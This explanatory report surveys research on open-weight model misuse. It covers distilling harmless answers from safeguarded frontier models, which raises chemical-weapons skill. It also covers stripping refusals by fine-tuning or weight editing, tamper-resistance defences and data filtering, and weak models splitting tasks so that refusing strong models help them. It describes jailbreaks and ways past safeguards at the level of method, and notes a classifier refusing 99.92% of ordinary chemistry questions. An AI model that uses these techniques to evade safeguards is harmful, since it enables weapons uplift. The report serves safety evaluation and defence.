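W is the weak model's score before training, F is its score after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model's score. If the weak model scores 1.0 before training and 1.78 after, and the strong model scores 3.0, the PGR is (1.78 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.78 / 2.0, or 39%. A PGR of 0% means that training did not change the weak model's score, and 100% means that it matched the strong model. The PGR is negative if training lowered the weak model's score, and above 100% if the weak model beat the strong one.

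For S, the researchers needed Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. They had no such version, so they used a jailbreak. The jailbreak does not seem to have lowered Claude's performance, at least on harmless chemistry, where Claude scored 2.85 with it and 2.75 without it.

They calculated the PGR for each task and averaged the results with equal weight. They excluded any task on which Claude did not lead the weak model by more than four standard errors, because dividing by a tiny gap would produce extreme percentages.

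PGR is a share of the gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. The paper's estimates of the effect of length imply a gap of roughly 1.3 points on the 8-point scale. If so, recovering 39% of it is a gain of about half a point.

### How much the students gained

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, the most of the four models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, recovered 24.7%. Scored with the keyword rubrics, the 70B model recovered 61.5%, but the 38.8% figure is more credible given what the rubrics reward.

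Two baselines tested whether the frontier model was necessary. In one, the open-weight model was trained on questions and answers it had written itself. In the other, it was trained on a similar amount of text from open chemistry textbooks. Both produced small gains at best, and some models got worse. The result for Llama 3.3 70B after textbook training was −4.6%. When the researchers recast the textbook sections as questions and answers, in case the format was the obstacle, the result was −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

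Kaunismaa and colleagues take this as further evidence that public data is not enough for the method to work. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the textbooks covered only high-school to undergraduate material and don't represent the published chemistry literature well. But the baselines show that extra practice at writing procedures, or extra reading about chemistry, does not automatically produce the effect.

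Removing the refusals did little damage to Llama, so the training probably did more than repair that damage. When the researchers tested the altered and original versions on harmless chemistry, they scored 0.81 and 0.87. That difference is about 3% of the gap to Claude on the same tasks.

The choice of teacher mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. They trained Llama on answers about the same harmless substances from successive Anthropic and OpenAI models, and its results improved with every release. With answers from Claude Opus 4, the PGR reached 71.1%. That figure still uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as S, so Llama had covered most of the distance to Sonnet's level, not to Opus 4's. One task, with a PGR of about 180%, also raised the average. If all eight tasks counted towards the figure, the other seven averaged around 56%.

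An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release. The Llama weights did not change, but the model someone could build from them got better at weapons tasks each time another company released a stronger teacher. A developer who tests an open-weight model before release, even with this attack, learns only how dangerous existing teachers can make it.

More training data also raised scores. On some tasks they were still rising at the largest dataset tested, but on others they levelled off early.

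### How close the harmless field has to be

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether Llama had learned only to imitate Claude's confident, detailed style, which impresses a judge. They varied the subject of the training material and kept the teacher, the student and the eight tasks the same.

| Subject of the training answers | Gap recovered (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Harmless synthesis in the same branch of chemistry as the weapons tasks | 33.7% ± 3.6 |
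| The same branch, without synthesis | 28.6% ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| A different branch of chemistry | 11.2% ± 3.5 |
| Synthesis in that different branch | 7.4% ± 3.4 |

All these answers were similar in length and format, so style should have helped about equally in every row. If the bottom two rows show roughly what style and general scientific competence contribute, then at least two thirds of the 33.7% came from something specific to the field.

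Biology training did unusually well on one of the eight tasks, which mainly concerns a biological weapon. Other tasks require skills that many sciences share. One is mostly about laboratory safety, and training in almost any technical subject helped with it. The researchers suspected that common methods of chemical analysis explained some of the other gains, but when they scored the subgoals separately, the results fit that explanation for two tasks and not for a third.

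Kaunismaa and colleagues find the fall-off somewhat encouraging for defenders, since a provider would have to restrict only a limited area of harmless knowledge. But many chemists and their students work in that area every day.

### What the safeguards prevented

The teacher's safeguards did reduce the gain. The researchers trained one Llama model on answers about chemical weapons, obtained by jailbreaking Claude, and another on harmless answers generated in the same way. Training on the harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the harmless ones, so anyone limited to permitted answers lost about a third of the possible gain.

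That fraction is uncertain. The researchers removed the agents in the eight tasks from the harmful training set to avoid training on the test. Someone with an unsafeguarded teacher would have no reason to do this and might gain more, in which case the safeguards are worth more than a third. Kaunismaa and colleagues lean towards a lower figure, because their jailbreak slightly raised Claude's scores on harmless tasks and they suspect it also improved the harmful training data.

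Harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 recovered more of the gap than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the better teacher more than made up for the restriction to harmless answers.

Stricter filtering can block ordinary questions without preventing this effect. Anthropic had guarded one demonstration system with input and output classifiers, and it had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of the researchers' ordinary chemistry questions, but training on the answers it did give still raised harmful skill. Its developers had measured a much lower refusal rate, 26.05%, on a standard set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

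Classifiers have improved since. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs and reports that the production version was the most robust and had acceptable refusal rates in its first week on live traffic. But most live traffic has nothing to do with chemistry, so the refusal rate could be low overall and still be high for chemists. The newer classifiers, which evaluate a question and its answer together, would still not flag a harmless pair.

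### Added or elicited

The training could have given Llama new knowledge or got it to use knowledge it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more likely to produce behaviour it was already capable of, and creation as extending the range of behaviour it can produce. Fine-tuning on examples can do either, and if the examples are good enough, it may pass on behaviour that the student would not have produced by itself.

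Kaunismaa and colleagues call their method an "elicitation attack", but their evidence is mixed on whether it only draws out abilities the model already has. In one test, they put some of the harmless examples in Llama's prompt instead of training on them. This recovered at most 17.5% of the gap, and going from 20 examples to 50 brought no improvement. Because Llama's weights had not changed, the gain must have come from abilities it already had, plus whatever it could pick up from reading the examples. The comparison is rough because the researchers prepared this data a little differently, but it suggests that nearly half of the 38.8% recovered with training was available without it.

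The rest is harder to explain as elicitation alone. If Llama had needed only practice, training on its own answers should have helped more than it did. Llama also improved steadily as the teachers got better, which suggests that it was learning something from their answers.

To test directly whether Llama had learned new facts, the researchers measured how often its answers on four of the tasks contained a valid sequence of reactions, before and after training. On one task the rate rose from 0% to 11%, which Kaunismaa and colleagues describe as a model learning harmful knowledge from harmless data. The rate fell from 23% to 0% on another task and barely changed on the remaining two.

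The gain is weaker evidence than the loss because, with 40 answers per task, 11% is only four or five answers, which could be chance. A fall from about nine answers to none is much less likely to be chance. A score of 0 out of 40 also doesn't prove that Llama lacked the knowledge, since a model may know something but rarely produce it. Sequences counted as valid if they appeared in strong models' high-scoring answers, without laboratory confirmation.

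Research on ordinary facts is consistent with this. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tracked which facts a model came to answer correctly during fine-tuning, though they were not in its training examples. These were mostly facts the model already "half knows", meaning that the researchers could detect a weak association before training. Where they found no such association, the model showed essentially no improvement. Fine-tuning also made the model get some things wrong that it had previously got right, as seems to have happened with Llama.

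Restoring knowledge that a model lacks seems to take much more text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins removed. Fine-tuning on the missing families restored nearly all of the lost performance, though larger models required more resources. The paper also cites work on an ordinary language model with filtered pretraining data, which took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 10 million tokens, and none of it was the dangerous material itself. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that Llama already had a good deal of the relevant knowledge.

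*CyberForge* (2026) sorts the gains more directly, using open-weight models trained on records of a teacher working through software-security problems. All six pairings of student and teacher improved on a benchmark, by between 3.3 and 14.7 points. The researchers grouped the problems each student solved by whether the student could solve them before training, its teacher could, or neither could. Training shifted every student towards problems that its teacher could solve. The largest student also solved ten problems that neither its teacher nor its own earlier version could solve, so copying cannot explain all of its gains. Unlike Llama, these students also gained from training on their own work, although on a second benchmark those with the stronger teacher did better by 2.4 to 6.7 points. Because the students trained on the target skill itself, the results help show whether training adds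 ability or elicits it, but they do not show harmless material producing harmful skill.

The most likely explanation for the chemistry result is that Llama learned better technique from its teacher and applied it to dangerous knowledge that it mostly already had. Consistent with this, Llama generally improved least on the tasks that depended most on knowing the right sequence of reactions. When the researchers supplied that sequence, the trained Llama also generally used it at least as well as the untrained one did. A firmer answer would require measuring how much information the training put into the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating teaching from elicitation, with safety evaluation as one of its aims.

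If training on harmless answers mainly helps a model use what it already knows, open-weight developers could limit the gain in harmful skill by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, because the harmless answers would not put the missing facts back. If the training also adds dangerous knowledge, filtering would help less.

### From text scores to real danger

The experiment used a judge model, whose ratings experts mostly agreed with, to score the quality of instructions. It did not test whether a person could follow them, which would also require materials, equipment and enough skill to notice when something was going wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a public question set to test a new model's knowledge of chemical threats, similarly cautions that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational ability to make weapons.

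Written tests still carry some weight. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that trials that found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It also notes that most earlier biology benchmarks tested a model with a single query. The chemistry experiment scored single answers too, which could understate the danger because a real user could ask follow-up questions and have mistakes corrected. The scores could also overstate the danger, because the judge missed half the planted errors and one error can ruin a procedure.

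The paper also used only eight tasks, and the experts saw only four of them. Its margins of error reflect how much a model's answers varied on those same tasks, so they don't show how well the result would hold up on others.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and both sides of the comparison have moved since. Rearranging the definition of PGR shows what this could mean:

F = W + PGR × (S − W)

If instructions became dangerous at a score of 3.0 and training always recovered 39% of the gap between a model and its teacher, an open-weight model that starts at 1.0 would need a teacher scoring about 6.1 to reach the threshold. One that starts at 2.0 would need a teacher scoring about 4.6. The threshold is invented, and nobody has shown that the share recovered stays constant as models improve, but the example illustrates the researchers' main worry that an open-weight model well below a dangerous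 level could cross it after training if the frontier model far exceeds it.

Better open-weight models also change what counts as uplift. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared the trained Llama with the untrained one. Much stronger models than either can now be downloaded, so the fair measure of added danger is how much harmless training improves the best open-weight model available. The Beam report makes a similar comparison in biology, between the new model and open-weight ones, and judges the new model's marginal contribution immaterial. If the newest open-weight models already write good procedures, harmless training may add little, but only because much of the danger is already present in those models.

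The chemistry result still appears to rest on one team's experiments. Studies in other fields are similar but do not replicate it. OpenAI's cybersecurity study is related, but it is mainly about the value of exact reasoning traces. In slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Kaunismaa and colleagues left open whether the method works in biology, which they think depends more on knowledge. If the training mostly improves technique, it should work less well there.

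The slides also list possible defences, such as vetting customers before giving them access to advanced scientific help. Others would alter the open-weight model by making it unlearn dangerous facts or by teaching it false ones. These changes would target the knowledge that harmless training seems to build on, but they would have to survive any further training by the model's next owner.

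## How fine-tuning removes the safeguards of an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. They don't need training data from a stronger model, because the weights already contain the capability, and refusal training is often the only safeguard. A small amount of further training removes most of the refusals and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The second approach has worked better so far, but it suits only some kinds of capability.

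### Why refusals are shallow

A reply that opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse, so training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment and found it was common. When they made a model without safety training more likely to begin with a standard refusal, it became about as safe as a safety-trained model.

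The KL divergence gives a way to measure this. Here it compares a model after safety training with the base model it came from, and the divergence over a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(whole reply) = KL(token 1) + KL(token 2) + KL(token 3) + …

Each term is an average over the ways the reply might have begun. In a shallowly aligned model, the first few terms make up nearly all of the total. Beyond them, the aligned model and its base model would continue a reply in much the same way, so the base model's knowledge is still available to any reply that gets past its opening. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models this way.

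Refusal also depends largely on a small part of the model's internal activity, known as the refusal direction, which Budathoki and colleagues measured in their student models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers suppressed activity along this direction. When the researchers added activity along it, the models refused harmless instructions too.

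Later studies found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, apparently because the different refusals share a common core. Refusal therefore still seems compact enough to be easy to target.

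Recognising harm appears to be a separate mechanism from refusing. According to a summary of this research in *Minionese* (2026), a model can still represent a request as harmful internally while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. So a model that has stopped refusing may understand a dangerous request as well as before.

### What further training does to refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. Companies that let customers fine-tune closed models therefore run a related risk, although they can screen the training data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

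Harmful fine-tuning works quickly because the model can already write harmful answers and only has to become less likely to open with a refusal. Every training example pushes it that way by showing a model complying. Harmless fine-tuning probably weakens refusals for a similar reason, as harmless distillation seems to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals in Llama 3.1 8B both after training on medical questions and after training on general instructions. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

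Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *TamperBench*, trying nine kinds of tampering, both harmful and harmless, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which measures, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. For each attack, they searched for the version that made the model most harmful without lowering its score by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

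Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. Larger models were no more resistant, though only a few were tested, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

The limit on lost capability makes these scores more informative. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model complies with almost any request but may be too damaged to help much. With the limit, the attacked models kept at least nine tenths of their original score.

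Editing the weights directly can remove refusals without training examples. The refusal direction corresponds to particular weights, so an edit to them persists whenever the altered file is used. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test in which the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards of Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused.

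Cost is not a major obstacle for much larger models either. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues reported fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for less than about $500. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 100% to about 5%. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, called removing safeguards from the models her team had tested "pretty trivial and low-cost" in an interview for RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

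### How far an adversary could raise the skill

Someone who has removed a model's refusals can keep training it to make it better at harmful tasks. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one like it from scratch.

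Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities, as measured by benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained one version for biology, with practice in searching the web, and another for cybersecurity, with hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text.

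Refusals can make a test badly understate a model's capabilities. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored higher than human experts had. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

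Wallace and colleagues compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

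The cybersecurity training had very little effect. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that more hacking practice did not fix, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach.

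According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High in either field, which helped OpenAI decide to release it. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data were limited and they gave the model only simple tools. But they did not give rival open-weight models the same training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

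The study is careful and unusually frank, but it gives much less reassurance about later models. It argued that even the worst version of gpt-oss was no more dangerous than a closed model that OpenAI already considered below High. By October 2026, RAND was describing the open-weight models it had tested as comparable in capability to frontier ones. Moonshot says that its newer Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but outperforms Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An open-weight model of similar ability lacks the classifiers around those two, so it is no longer very reassuring to hear that an open-weight model is no more dangerous than the closed ones.

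Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open-weight releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level. They argued that developers should therefore consider how dangerous a model is in itself, as well as how it compares with the last one. In 2025, most developers did not seem to be measuring either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards. The experiment on Kimi K2.5 shows how cheaply an outsider can remove refusals, but the fall in refusals does not measure how much skill a well-funded adversary could then add.

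### Training a model to resist tampering

If refusals are too easy to remove, a developer might try to train a model so that they survive. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented an influential method of this kind, known as TAR, and described it as the first to hold up under the rigorous attacks they considered. It rehearses the attack during training. Methods like it minimise a loss of roughly this form:

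loss = L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

Here θ is the model's weights, and L(θ) is low when the model refuses harmful requests and stays useful on others. The developer simulates an attack on θ, which produces the altered weights θ′. The penalty R(θ′) is high if the attack succeeded, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The developer therefore trains the model to be safe both before and after the simulated attack.

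The weakness is in θ′, because the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate and how long to run them. A real attacker chooses later, after getting the finished weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen defences and found some version of this problem in all of them. Most of the defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Three instead try to make the model useless if somebody trains it on harmful data.

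Zloczower and colleagues then tested six defences on four models with the simplest escalation available, continued training. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. In the most aggressive runs on Llama 3.1 8B, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. One defence kept harmfulness low throughout, but only on Zephyr 7B. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as its general ability declined, which is at least a partial success for the defender.

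TAR has fared poorly in independent tests. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes as small as a new random seed overturned the original conclusions about TAR and another defence. Hossain and colleagues found that the publicly released TAR model was somewhat more resistant than the undefended Llama 3 8B, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to answer in the required format accounted for about 0.08 of that difference, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

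These defences do better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to a short run with very little harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster against it. Booster then cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful against someone careless, or for a company that sells fine-tuning and controls how long customers train. Booster failed against the full-strength attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion.

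*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer locks a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example by encryption, and leaves the rest open for users to train. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the locked part, on the grounds that this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This exclusion seems to make the defence look stronger than it is, since a determined attacker would presumably try one of these methods.

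Accidental damage is an easier problem, because the person doing the fine-tuning wants the safeguards to survive. RefusalGuard preserved most of a model's refusals through harmless training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights. Refusals are easy to remove because they are represented compactly, and they should be fairly easy to restore for the same reason. Neither method helps if the model's owner doesn't want it to refuse.

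### Removing the knowledge in advance

A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. It targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, and measured it with a public set of multiple-choice questions.

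Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents. Another version used a small classifier to review some of them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

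The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version of the test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives the researchers applied after pretraining. One of these was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

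Filtering lasts longer than refusal training because an attacker has to supply the missing facts and train the model on them. A model with refusal training already has the dangerous knowledge, so a few examples of compliance are enough to make it answer. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues also fits this explanation, since harmless answers seemed mainly to help a model apply dangerous knowledge it already had.

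Somebody who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands, so O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tried training models on deliberately false biology, a defence that Kaunismaa and colleagues later suggested. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores.

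In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the method more precise by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a page about farming contains two sentences about disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark individual tokens and prevented the model from learning to predict them. In the stricter version, they also replaced those tokens with a blank. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving closely related knowledge of biology.

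After the stricter token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models across the range they tested. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, and their scores in biology dropped slightly.

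Refusal training also worked better after token filtering. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one after the same training, with no notable rise in refusals to other questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered model needed little knowledge of medicine to know when to refuse, because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

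The two studies agree less about whole-document filtering than their summaries suggest. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to restore a 1.8-billion-parameter model to normal performance. The strict token filter required 13 times as much as unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, but the document filter required only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage with document filters, but they used larger models, studied a narrower subject, and measured answers to questions rather than prediction of text. Any of these could explain the difference, so the tenfold figure may not hold for other subjects.

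Partially filtering the pretraining data may accomplish very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a scientific abstract containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence they tested. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text could read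 it themselves. That limits the danger if the person lacks only a fact, but less so if they need help to understand or apply it. A more capable model could also supply the text.

The missing data may also be easy to obtain, and in protein models, fine-tuning restored most of what filtering had removed. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited filtering as a reason it is safe to release their weights. The protein results suggest that these developers should test that claim for each kind of model, using data an attacker could plausibly get.

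Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. They suggest that a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a bad request, without learning any particular facts. Filtering works better on precise scientific knowledge, because that knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents.

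Both filtering studies used small models, and those in O'Brien and colleagues' study were weaker than other open models of their size. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or work it out from material in the prompt.

Programming is the hardest case for filtering training data. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and a model can lose most of it and still be useful for other things. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a program takes mostly the same skill as finding and repairing it. A developer could leave out manuals on writing malware, but the cybersecurity results for gpt-oss suggest that this would not remove much, because the model was limited by its general ability to plan, use tools and persist. Those are the abilities developers most want to improve, and filtering out the text that teaches them would mean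 giving up on a model that can write software.

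## How an unrestricted model can draw on a safeguarded one

A weaker model can also draw on a stronger one without any training. Its requests leave out the harmful goal and cover only pieces of work that the stronger model is permitted to do.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that two models can do harm together that neither does alone. In one test, the models had to write 300 working programs, each with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0% because it refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B usually complied but seldom wrote a working program, and scored 2.0%. Together they scored 42.7%. Having Llama work through the tasks in stages by itself raised its score only to 3.3%, so the gain came from combining the models rather than from working in stages.

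The gain varied a lot between weak models. With Claude's help, Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, but Llama 2 13B reached only 4.0%. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, which could be chance. GPT-4 judged the programs, because having experts check about 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. In a separate test with explicit images, the researchers judged the pictures themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. They again found large gains, from 2% to 30% on one set of 100 tasks.

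### Deciding what counts as a gain

If a weak model could have completed a task alone, its success with help is little evidence that the help mattered. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) scored results assembled from the replies of eight models, for 600 harmful aims, and found that stronger models tended to produce riskier results. But it did not measure how much riskier these results were than what someone could get by asking directly, so the scores don't show what decomposition adds.

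Russinovich and colleagues designed their cybersecurity experiment to isolate what the strong model adds. They count a task only if the strong model can solve it but refuses to under a test policy, and the weak model fails it with the same tools.

If the strong model can't solve a task, it has no capability to pass on, so a failure with its help isn't evidence about safeguards. Counting only the tasks that the strong model can solve excludes many of them. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 tasks in CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25. On BountyBench, which uses real flaws in real software, GPT-5.5 solved 23 of 43 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 14.

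The strong model also has to refuse the whole task, because otherwise an attacker could ask it directly. Russinovich and colleagues checked the records for an explicit refusal, because a model can fail a task without refusing it.

The condition on the weak model is the easiest to get wrong, because the software around that model improves its results by keeping notes, running commands and recovering from errors. With this software and no outside help, Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks. If the researchers had given the software only to the assisted model, they would have credited the strong model with the software's contribution.

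Each model had up to three attempts at a task, and one success was enough. The researchers fixed the list of qualifying tasks before they allowed any consultation, and then measured:

uplift = qualifying tasks solved with consultation / all qualifying tasks

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had already used nearly the same conditions to build a set of multiple-choice biology questions for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). They kept only questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without such restrictions could answer. Of the 4,800 questions generated, 50 met these criteria. GPT-5 got only 1.3% of them right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak model that consulted GPT-5 got 45.3% right.

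The fair comparison is with the weak model alone, which scored close to chance, so the gain is smaller than the apparent 44 points. If the questions had four options each, chance would be 25% and the gain about 20 points. Brown and colleagues also found that when a strong model was willing to answer directly, consulting it in pieces gave worse results than asking it the whole question. The method's value therefore seems to lie in getting past refusals. GPT-5 still answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so its safeguards blocked some of the help.

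### What consultation added in cybersecurity

In both of the Microsoft paper's cybersecurity tests, a program checks whether an attempt succeeded. CyBench requires an exact match to a hidden answer, and BountyBench requires an attack that works on the flawed software but fails once the official fix is in place. The table shows how many qualifying tasks three of the weak models solved with help, with 95% ranges calculated from those counts.

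| Weak model | Task set | Consulting GPT-5.5 | Consulting Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | CyBench | 8 of 14 (33–79%) | 7 of 9 (45–94%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | CyBench | 2 of 21 (3–29%) | 4 of 15 (11–52%) |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | CyBench | 6 of 21 (14–50%) | 6 of 15 (20–64%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | BountyBench | 3 of 9 (12–65%) | 2 of 3 (21–94%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | BountyBench | 2 of 15 (4–38%) | 1 of 8 (2–47%) |
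| Muse-Glimmer-30B | BountyBench | 0 of 22 (0–15%) | 0 of 13 (0–23%) |

The ranges are wide because so few tasks qualified. They come from the Wilson formula, one of the methods that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for small test sets:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. For 8 of 14, p is 0.571 and the formula gives 0.556 ± 0.230, or roughly 33% to 79%. The more familiar textbook formula can be badly wrong for small samples. For Muse's 0 of 22, it would give a range of exactly 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the model could never succeed. The Wilson formula treats the tasks as independent, so its ranges may be too narrow if several tasks depend on the same trick.

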